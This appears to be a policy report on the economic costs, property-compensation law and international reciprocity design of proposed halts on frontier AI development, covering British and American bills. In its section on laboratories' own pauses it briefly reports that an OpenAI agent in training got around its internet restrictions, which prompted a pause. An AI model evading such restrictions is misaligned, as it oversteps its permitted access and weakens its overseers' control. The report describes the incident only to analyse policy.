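### Who pays under each kind of halt

| What the halt stops | Who pays first | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Shareholders of AI companies; customers who would have had better models | Little present revenue, but much of the companies' market value |
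| New data centres | Builders, chip suppliers, lenders and the states that host the sites | About 1% of GDP in the first year, before any fall in share prices |
| Models in use | Users, and the companies that sell to them | About $138 billion a year in sales, plus the benefit to users above what they pay |

A ban on larger training runs might improve the companies' finances for a while, because they would save some of their research money and keep their customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 and $2 billion on serving customers.

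Anthropic's investors would lose, however, because they have paid for growth. Some of them valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Chinese developers are months behind, so foreign competitors could soon match a halted company's product, perhaps at a lower price.

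The losses would then spread to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If its sales stopped growing, it could not pay, and the cloud companies that had built data centres for it would have to find other tenants.

The loss from a ban on new data centres depends on how far each project has got. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power. If the ban came before the chips arrived, the chips could go to another buyer, but up to $2.7 billion would be tied up in a site with no obvious second use. Lenders and funds would bear some of the loss, because companies increasingly finance these projects through leases, private credit and bonds backed by the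 sites' income.

The planned spending is concentrated in a few states. IPM cites projections of $638 billion over three years in Texas, $249 billion in Virginia, $169 billion in Ohio and $160 billion in Georgia. These states would lose construction jobs, but not many permanent ones, because a finished data centre employs few people. Generous tax exemptions for the industry would limit some states' revenue losses, and residents might be spared higher electricity bills.

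Sanders's data centre moratorium would cost more as it went on, because operators could not replace ageing chips with faster models. Its export ban would also cost American chip companies foreign sales.

Withdrawing models would hurt the most people. Sales revenue leaves out much of the loss, since many people use AI for free or would pay more than they do. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American adults got about $97 billion of benefit from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month. Use has grown a lot since, so the figure is probably higher now. Companies that had rebuilt their software or customer service around a model would also have to pay to undo the work.

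No bill before Congress or Parliament orders a general withdrawal of AI models, but the American superintelligence bill might cause a partial one through its rules on removing dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Removing a model's ability to find flaws in other people's software may also make it worse at finding flaws in its owner's software.

### What the laboratories' own pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, which gives a little direct evidence about short halts. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training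 environments for several weeks. It still earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's growth slowed in that quarter, and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The pause could have contributed, but the computing bill is a more obvious cause of the loss. Mint's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $19 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months, or $480 million a week. That is roughly the most a pause could directly waste at a company of this size, because some of the idle chips can serve customers instead.

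OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). On 28 September the press reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A day later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March, so it evidently did not think the pauses had ruined its prospects.

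We can learn little about a long halt from these episodes. The companies chose when to stop, kept selling their existing models, and could tell investors that they would start again. A two-week pause takes two weeks off a lead of several months, but a two-year pause would erase the whole lead, and its later weeks would do the company more harm than its early ones. Mowshowitz also notes that the only step Anthropic will take alone to slow its frontier work is admitting outside evaluators, and that it wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

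### The growth a country would give up

Estimates of AI's future benefits differ enormously, mainly because economists disagree about how many jobs AI could do. At the cautious end is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work people do, that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, and that each automated task will cost about 14.4% less. The gain in productivity is the product of the three:

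0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is somewhat more hopeful. It estimated in 2025 that generative AI would make American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and nearly 3% higher by 2055. If the gain grew steadily to 1.5% over ten years, it would total about 7.5% of one year's GDP, or $2.4 trillion.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which AI automates research as well as ordinary production. Growth speeds up slowly, leaving output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links". If a project needs ten steps and machines do nine of them almost instantly, the tenth still limits how fast the project can be finished.

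Explosive-growth models remove that limit. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), companies reinvest the proceeds of AI in more chips and better algorithms, which automate more tasks and produce more to reinvest. Economists often call growth explosive when it passes 30% a year, enough to double an economy in less than three years. Compared with ordinary 2% growth, one year at 30% adds an extra 28% of GDP, so in these models even a short delay would be very expensive.

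A halt would not forfeit all of these gains. Acemoglu's estimate depends mostly on companies adopting tools similar to today's, which would stay on the market under a cap on training. Explosive growth requires AI that can do nearly everything people do, including AI research, and such a system would be at or near the level of capability that halt plans are meant to prevent. A halt would therefore cost the most when it stopped the most dangerous systems. Critics who count explosive growth as a cost of a halt have to accept that very powerful AI may be close, and supporters can't claim that a halt would be cheap if they think superintelligence is near.

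### When a halt is worth its cost

A halt pays for itself if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* is the cost of the halt.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States. American agencies value a safety rule at roughly $10 million or more for each death it prevents. With 340 million people, *L* is about $3,400 trillion, or more than 100 years of GDP. For *C*, take the lost investment and the fall in spending (about 2% of GDP, or $0.6 trillion) and add every gain in the Penn Wharton estimate for ten years ($2.4 trillion). The total is $3 trillion. The halt breaks even when

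Δ*p* = 3 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 0.09%,

or about one chance in 1,100. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would need to believe only that the halt removed a hundredth of it.

The figure for *L* is open to doubt, because agencies derive the $10 million from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, and no country could pay 100 years of GDP for anything. But if *L* were ten times smaller, the break-even point would still be below 1%. *L* also leaves out foreigners and future generations, so it is too low for anyone who cares about them.

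Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified without counting future generations. He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He considers safety work in general, and a halt is only one way to spend the money.

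A halt is harder to justify if AI would make people much richer. Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), models an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time, ending both the growth and the danger. When to do so depends on *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 today. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but lowers everyone's chance of survival by 1%, a loss worth *v*% of consumption. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until *v* reaches 10.

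In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, society should run it for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone died along the way. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a parameter of 2 instead of 1 in the model's formula), society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer. With the same parameter, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction, because people who already live well can gain only so much from consuming more. Jones adds that people should accept more risk if AI would also cure diseases and lengthen lives, since it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

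In Jones's model, switching off the AI ends the danger, but a unilateral halt would leave developers abroad at work and so might remove only part of the risk. Suppose the risk is 2% a year and *v* is 6. A halt that removed all of the risk would be worth 6 × 2% = 12% of consumption a year, more than the 10% growth it gave up. If the halt removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth 6 × 0.4% = 2.4%, and the country should continue developing AI. The partial halt would still be worthwhile if it reduced growth by only one percentage point.

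How much risk an American halt would remove depends on how much time it gained, which could be a few months or several years, and on whether anyone used that time to make AI safer. Someone who thinks Chinese developers would take less care than American ones could expect a unilateral halt to make catastrophe more likely, in which case no value of *L* would justify it. For Britain, both the cost and the reduction in risk would be small, because a ban there would mostly affect one company and would hardly delay frontier AI development.

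### The strategic cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. He also said the bill would weaken American security by giving China a strategic advantage in the most important technology of the coming decades, and would not remove the underlying risks.

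The point about speculation is the weaker one, because an uncertain danger still counts in proportion to its probability. The statement also calls the bill a sweeping ban on future advances, although only its ban on superintelligence is permanent. But if the safety rules that would end the pause took years to write, the difference would matter little to a company waiting for them.

The argument about China is stronger. In terms of the break-even rule, ITIF claims that Δ*p* is close to zero and that *C* includes a loss of military power, which none of the growth models measure. A country with better AI might find flaws in its rival's computer networks sooner, or design weapons faster. Sanders's answer is a better defense of a joint halt than of a unilateral one. He says avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately need cooperation with China, as Reagan cooperated with Gorbachev on nuclear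 arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Supporters of a halt can also reply that narrow AI would stay legal. A program that steers a drone or reads satellite images does not need to match humans at most mental tasks, and it can take far less computing power than a frontier model. Some of the medical research that ITIF fears losing could continue for the same reasons. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, needed a tiny fraction of the 10^25 FLOP at which the American pause would begin.

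The reply is much less convincing for hacking and intelligence analysis, where the best tools are increasingly general models. Under the British draft, even the armed forces could not deliberately improve a model's ability to break into networks autonomously, while a foreign army could. A government could limit this loss by exempting defensive research, but the exempt laboratories would then be working on a skill that the law treats as a warning sign.

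## Who would be exempted or compensated?

Neither the British draft nor Sanders's data centre bill would compensate the owners of the models, chips and buildings it affects, and neither exempts existing property. The one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's American superintelligence bill mentions neither exemptions nor compensation. Owners would therefore have to rely on constitutional law, human rights law and investment treaties, which protect some of them much better than others.

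### What happens to existing property

Under ControlAI's May draft, the British bill would take effect three months after royal assent. It would not punish anyone for a model they had already trained. But a company that kept running a superintelligence after that date would commit the offence again each day, regardless of when it had built the system. The draft does not forbid possession, so the company could keep the weights in storage. A less capable model could stay on sale, but its developer could no longer deliberately train it to be better at hacking.

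Ministers could also use an emergency direction to switch off an existing model whose owner had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would have to consider the effect on the owner's lawful business and whether a milder step would be enough, but would not have to compensate the owner for the interruption.

Sanders's data centre moratorium, U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, would stop work even on half-built sites, because construction may not "commence or proceed". Finished data centres could keep running with their existing equipment.

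The pause in the American superintelligence bill would also start immediately. Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, Stan reports. The charter requirement for sales could bring old models under the law, since even GPT-4 probably exceeds the bill's compute threshold.

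### Exempting what already exists

A legislature can exempt existing models (known as grandfathering) or apply the new rules to them. An exemption lets customers keep the products they use and gives owners less reason to sue. It also favors whichever company is ahead when the law takes effect. In 1986, the United States banned civilians from buying new machine guns but exempted those already registered. The exempt guns now sell for many times the price of comparable new ones, because nobody can add to the supply. The company with the best exempt model would have a similar advantage at home, though foreign competitors could still overtake it.

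Exempting a model is harder than exempting a gun because developers can keep improving a model after its release. An exemption would have to cover use of the model as it stood on a given date and treat further training as new development.

The cutoff date for an exemption matters a great deal. If Parliament exempted every model finished before the British act took effect, a company with enough chips to complete a run the size of Aguirre's cap in 90 days could start on the day of royal assent and finish just in time. It would also have had months of warning while the bill went through Parliament.

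Property owners have rushed to act before a restriction reached them. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where American law restricts logging around the nests of a protected woodpecker. In 2003 they reported that landowners close to existing colonies cut their pines earlier, before the birds could move in. AI developers racing to meet a deadline would probably also cut back on safety testing, and they could build the models that the law was meant to prevent.

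Lawmakers can avoid a rush by choosing a date that has already passed. British governments often apply tax changes from the day a minister announces them. The rule would not punish past conduct if it penalised only later use of the model. But it would be unfair to expect companies to stop work whenever a backbencher publishes a bill that will probably fail. The day a government adopts the bill seems a better choice, since companies would then have good reason to expect it to pass.

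### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Even if a bill does not mention compensation, an owner can sue the federal government for it. A successful suit could make a halt more expensive but would not normally stop it.

A taking is clearest when the government acquires the property. In 2026 Sanders proposed, separately from his halt bills, that the government acquire 50% of the stock of major AI companies. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this would be a taking even if Sanders called it a tax. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking even though New York had only required a landlord to accept a cable company's equipment on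 her roof.

The halt bills mostly leave owners in possession and restrict what they may do. For such rules, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). A railway company wanted to put an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered:

- the economic impact on the owner;
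- how far the rule interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could reasonably have counted on when investing;
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a general rule for the common good.

The railway received nothing, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station. Even a very large loss may not entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of a man's land from $800,000 to about $60,000, and he got no compensation.

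A government defending a halt would probably begin with *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler had lawfully built a brewery before Kansas banned alcohol. The brewery was worth $10,000 for brewing and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. The Court held that Kansas owed him nothing for forbidding a use that the legislature considered harmful to health, morals or safety.

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) limits this principle. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state banned building on them. The Court ruled that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless long-standing property or nuisance law already forbade that use. A legislature cannot avoid this rule just by declaring the use harmful. South Carolina paid more than $1.5 million to settle.

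The *Lucas* rule does not help an owner whose land keeps some value, and it probably does not cover movable property. The Court remarked that anyone who owns goods for sale ought to know that new regulation might make them worthless. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it had already upheld a ban on selling artefacts containing eagle feathers, even feathers collected legally before the ban. Traders could still keep the artefacts or give them away, and the Court thought lost profits were a weak basis for a takings claim.

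In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes movable property, just as when it takes land. Federal rules had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up.

Trade secrets can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company had submitted research data to get its pesticides approved. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, and the Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because companies submitted it under a law that set out how the government might use it.

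### Weights, chips and a half-built data centre

**Model weights.** A ban on training larger models would leave a company's existing weights untouched, and *Allard* suggests that the company could not recover the profits it had hoped to make. A ban on using an existing model would do much more damage, since weights have hardly any other use. A claim for compensation would then depend largely on what the company could reasonably have expected.

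The findings in S. 4214 quote the heads of leading AI companies asking for regulation or a slower pace, including Sam Altman of OpenAI on the need for an effective global regulatory framework. A government lawyer could argue that companies that asked for regulation cannot have been surprised by it. The companies could reply that the government was encouraging them, since President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A court would probably side with the government, because the rule concerns public safety and the companies would keep their property.

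The result would be different if officials took a copy of the weights to run or study, because that would resemble *Horne*. Destroying a dangerous model probably would not require payment. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down infected cedar trees, without paying for them, to protect nearby apple orchards.

**Trade secrets.** Companies would have to submit their development plans to the new American department. If Congress promised confidentiality and the department later passed the plans to a treaty inspectorate, the companies could rely on *Monsanto* to claim compensation. Congress could prevent most such claims by stating from the start who may see the plans. Companies might object that they had no real choice about submitting them, but in *Horne* the Court distinguished permission to sell dangerous pesticides from the ordinary right to sell raisins, and a charter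 for advanced AI looks much more like the pesticide permit.

Owners who are barred from using their chips for large training runs can still sell them or use them for other work, so they lose only part of the chips' value and have a weak claim to compensation. Aguirre's proposal for controls inside chips would probably survive a takings challenge too. *Loretto* was about another company's equipment on a landlord's property, and the Court distinguished it from rules that make landlords install their own smoke detectors. But if the government took custody of privately owned chips, the owners would have a strong claim under *Horne*.

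A company with a half-built data centre has the strongest claim against the bills as they stand. Under S. 4214, it might hold valid permits and have spent billions on a site that it suddenly could not finish. It would also be asking for money already spent on land and buildings, which courts take more seriously than hoped-for profits. The bill's aims weaken the government's position, because a moratorium that lasts until Congress shares out the industry's wealth and protects consumers' electricity bills is hard to present purely as a response to danger.

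The company could still lose. Its land would keep some value as a warehouse or ordinary industrial site, so *Lucas* would probably not apply. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The company's best reply is that the Tahoe freeze ended, whereas S. 4214 sets no end date and leaves it to future Congresses to end the freeze. A claim would be stronger for money spent before Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026 than after.

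### Britain and Europe

In Britain, Parliament can lawfully take property without paying for it. In 1964, Burmah Oil won a right to compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed during the Second World War. Parliament cancelled the claim with the War Damage Act 1965.

The main constraint is now Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. British judges can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. An owner who loses in the British courts can go to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order the state to pay compensation.

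The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a law strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner. If the state deprives someone of property, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, although *James v. United Kingdom* (1986) allows it to pay less than the market price for social reform. If the state only controls how an owner uses property, the court considers any lack of compensation but may still uphold the law.

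A ban on training or running certain models would probably count as control of use. During the BSE crisis of the 1990s, when a cattle disease spread to people, Britain banned the removal of meat from cattle heads, which put specialist firms out of business. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected the firms' complaint in *Pinnacle Meat Processors* (1998), even though Britain had not compensated them. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *Booker Aquaculture* (2003) that authorities could order the destruction of diseased stock at Scottish fish farms without compensation. An AI company seeking compensation would have to persuade judges that the danger from its model was less certain than that of a cattle or fish disease.

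Forfeiture could cause the British draft more trouble, because a cloud company that had innocently rented chips to a convicted developer would have no procedure for getting them back. In *AGOSI v. United Kingdom* (1986), British customs seized gold coins that smugglers had obtained from a German company by fraud. The company lost, but the court examined whether it had a fair chance to put its case. Parliament could add a procedure for innocent owners to the bill in a few lines.

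The three-month lead time might also matter. Britain's ban on fur farming took effect more than two years after it passed. The government could argue that it cannot wait that long to address a threat to national security.

### Foreign investors

Many governments have signed treaties that let foreign investors bring claims before international arbitrators. These treaties usually forbid expropriation without compensation and promise fair and equitable treatment.

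Large American AI companies could not easily use this route against Britain, because the two countries have no such investment treaty. They might try to claim through a subsidiary in a third country. Philip Morris tried something similar against Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes, moving its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after the government had announced the policy. In 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights. A claim would stand a better chance if the company had restructured before a halt looked likely.

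Some foreign shareholders could bring claims against the United States. The South Korean company SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, and the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States covers shares. But the agreement lets the United States invoke an exception for its essential security interests, and arbitrators must then accept that the exception applies. A law against systems capable of overthrowing the government would be an obvious reason to invoke it. Many of Britain's older treaties have no comparable clause, so Britain might face more risk from arbitration than the United States.

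Safety laws have nevertheless done fairly well in arbitration. Philip Morris also sued Uruguay over its cigarette packaging rules. In 2016 the tribunal held that the rules were a legitimate exercise of the state's power to protect public health, and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

### What governments have paid before

After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in 1996, the UK Parliament banned private ownership of almost all handguns. Owners surrendered about 160,000 of them, and the government paid roughly £90 million, or about £560 per gun. Owners could accept a flat rate, claim a list price or ask for an individual valuation. The government compensated dealers for their stock but not for lost business. One dealer, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected the case in 2000.

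The Fur Farming (Prohibition) Act 2000 went further by covering farmers' lost income as well as other losses from closing. Working out a fair formula was difficult. Farmers challenged the first compensation scheme, the High Court found it unlawful in 2003, and ministers had to write a second one.

Germany's nuclear exit is the closest precedent in size. In late 2010, parliament extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the decision and set closing dates, the last at the end of 2022, and the power companies sued.

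In December 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the nuclear exit. It held that closing the reactors was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired them, and that the companies had no right to the extra years parliament had briefly given them. However, it required a remedy for investments the companies had made because of the extension between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011, and for electricity that an earlier law had allowed RWE and Vattenfall to generate but that they could no longer produce.

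Parliament's first remedy did not satisfy the court. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. The deal also ended Vattenfall's arbitration claim for about €4.7 billion, which it had brought in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment agreement for the energy sector.

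A developer that built a data centre at the government's urging would have an argument similar to the one that succeeded in Germany. The ruling offers less support to a company that expected decades of income from models it had not yet trained.

### Paying when the law does not require it

The moral case for compensation is that a halt would benefit everyone while a few companies bore much of the cost. The Supreme Court has similarly described the purpose of the Fifth Amendment as stopping the government from making some people carry burdens that the public as a whole should bear. This argument is strongest for builders, lenders and chip owners, who did nothing to make AI systems dangerous.

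Compensation might also help a halt work. Opponents in Congress or Parliament may accept a ban more readily if their constituents do not lose their savings. If the government offered to buy chips, owners would have a reason to declare hardware that a compute register had missed. Companies that expected to recover their costs would have less reason to rush to beat a deadline or move their equipment abroad.

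The main economic objection is that owners who expect compensation invest too much. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will earn $130 million if the government does not ban it, and the chance of a ban is 30%. Without compensation, the expected return is

0.7 × $130 million = $91 million,

so a sensible investor does not build. If the government promises to refund the cost, the expected return rises to

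0.7 × $130 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $121 million,

and the investor builds a project that would probably not have been worth its cost to society. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro made the general version of this argument about land in 1984.

Many voters would resent paying some of the world's richest companies to stop doing something dangerous. AI investors knowingly took a risk in the hope of enormous gains. Full compensation at market prices would be unaffordable anyway, since Anthropic's valuation alone is nearly 5% of American GDP.

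A narrower scheme would meet much of the objection. The government could refund money spent on buildings and power equipment before a fixed date, buy chips at their depreciated price, and pay nothing for model weights or future profits. Spending after that date would not be refunded, so the scheme would not encourage new projects. If a full year of planned spending by the four largest investors were tied up in unfinished sites, refunding the buildings and power equipment, about a third of the total, would cost about $240 billion, or 0.75% of GDP. The actual cost should be lower, because some sites would be nearly finished and others could be used for something else.

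Compensation of this kind would shift the loss from shareholders and lenders to taxpayers without reducing it. A legislature that had to find $240 billion might prefer not to pass a halt at all. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, the cost of unfinished buildings would not justify delaying the ban, and legislators could reasonably pass it first and settle the claims afterwards, as Germany did.

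## Can a national halt depend on what other countries do?

A legislature that fears halting alone can tie its law to what other governments do. It could pass a halt that takes effect only after certain countries adopt similar rules, which lawyers call conditional entry into force. It could halt at once and let the law lapse if the others refuse. It could also keep its halt in place whatever happens abroad and penalise countries without similar rules. The last two options are reciprocity clauses, because the law's burdens or benefits depend on whether other countries adopt similar rules.

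### Laws that start only when others act

Neither of the superintelligence bills takes this form, but it has a long record elsewhere. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. Of the 44, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The requirement gave each of the 44 a veto, and India objected at the time to making the treaty depend on its consent.

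Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, and the network's stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. A halt law could also be introduced in stages. The compute register and inspections could start immediately, since they cost companies little, and the cap on training could take effect once other countries act.

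A trigger based on the members' combined share avoids the veto. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states agree to give their presidential electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the members hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and by 2024 the members were 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 votes. Many combinations of states could supply the remaining 61 votes, so no single state can block the compact.

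This would work less well for a halt because AI chips are concentrated in so few countries. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, so a law that took effect once countries with 80% of the total had joined could start without China. Only a trigger above 90% would guarantee that China was included. Lawmakers who care mainly about China might as well name it in the law, though China could then keep the law from taking effect.

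### A pause that others can end

Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human starts with the halt, then adds only a warning that the United States "may" lift its pause if other countries do not take similar steps. The plan sets no deadline and does not define a similar step.

The vagueness gives a president room to accept a partial concession. However, a foreign government would not know exactly what it had to do, and companies would not know when they could restart. Depending on whether they liked the pause, a president could also ignore other countries' refusals to keep it going or declare those countries uncooperative to end it.

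Later in the plan, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement. Members would restrict outsiders' access to high-end hardware and get technical help managing their own AI systems. Aguirre's plan therefore relies on the threat of resuming development to start negotiations, and on access to chips to persuade the remaining countries to join.

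### The export clause of S. 4214

Sanders's data centre moratorium, U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, contains the most severe reciprocity clause. Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would start on the day the bill became law. It would also cover sales of the hardware from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

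*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents the clause as a way to stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet". It lists three safeguards that a foreign country would need: AI must be safe and effective, workers must be protected, and AI must not harm the environment.

The bill itself requires much more. A foreign country would need a counterpart to every law that Congress must pass to end the moratorium, including laws on government approval of AI products before release and union jobs on site. Probably no country has all of these, so the clause would in practice be a worldwide embargo at first. The United States would not meet the condition either, because the moratorium lasts only until Congress passes such laws.

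The list is also a poor match for a halt. If Britain adopted the superintelligence bill and nothing else, it still could not buy American AI chips, because it would lack comparable rules on jobs and electricity bills. A country that met every condition could buy the chips and train a superintelligence, since the required approval applies only to releasing a product.

The clause does not specify who would judge whether a foreign law is comparable, although the Commerce Secretary would have to do so to enforce the ban. It has no procedure for a country to apply, no deadline for a decision and no waiver for allies. It also has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium.

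A trade dispute over shrimp shows how a court might treat the word "comparable". In 1989 the US Congress barred imports of wild shrimp from countries whose protections for sea turtles were not comparable to American ones. The appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the United States in 1998, partly because officials were insisting that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as the American one. In 2001 the judges accepted a revised version that allowed different programmes if they were comparably effective. A WTO member could challenge a chip embargo on similar grounds, though the United States would probably invoke the national security exception.

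### When penalties work

The global minimum tax is a more carefully designed penalty. More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If a country taxes a company's profits at 9%, the country where the parent company is based can collect the other 6%. If the parent's country does not collect it, other participating countries can. A low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out. Ireland, which had long attracted companies with a 12.5% rate, adopted the 15% minimum for companies of this size from 2024.

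The tax raises revenue for the countries that enforce it, while a chip embargo costs them sales. Nvidia and its shareholders would press for exemptions from the first day, and every exemption would give other countries less reason to join.

Penalties also work much better on small countries than on large ones. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parents from parts of the minimum tax, after Congress had drafted a retaliatory tax on foreign investors. S. 4214 has a related weakness. American export controls already keep many advanced chips out of China, so the embargo would put most of its new pressure on friendly countries such as Britain, France and Japan, where little frontier development takes place.

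### Duties to negotiate

Under section 40 of ControlAI's May draft, the British ban would take effect whatever other countries did. Section 32, in Part 5, would also require the Home Secretary to "seek to secure" an agreement that prohibits superintelligence worldwide and restricts its precursors. The agreement should provide for inspections, let more states join later and allow members to take measures to induce outsiders to join.

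Sections 33 and 34 would require meetings and preparedness plans involving the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Section 35 would require a yearly report to Parliament listing the government's steps towards a treaty. The first report would also have to state the government's negotiating objectives and assess which international forums could host the talks. Ministers could put sensitive material in a restricted annex and share it with other governments.

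These duties are hard to enforce. A minister who sent a few letters and convened two meetings a year could claim to be seeking an agreement, and British courts rarely second-guess how ministers conduct diplomacy. Section 1 lists "demonstrable progress" towards a treaty among its purposes, but nothing happens to the ban or the minister if there is none. The yearly report would at least make a lack of progress public. Parliament could strengthen it by requiring a vote, for example after the third report, on whether to keep the ban as it is or narrow it.

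The American superintelligence bill is similar. Roll Call reports that the bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. Sanders and Casar would also make it American policy to use measures such as export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world. The pause would end when the department completes its safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version, H.R. 10538, also requires the department to be fully staffed first. Because these conditions are domestic, a Chinese refusal to pause would not shorten the American pause.

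Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and lawmakers could then add a reciprocity clause to answer this objection.

### What AI companies have offered

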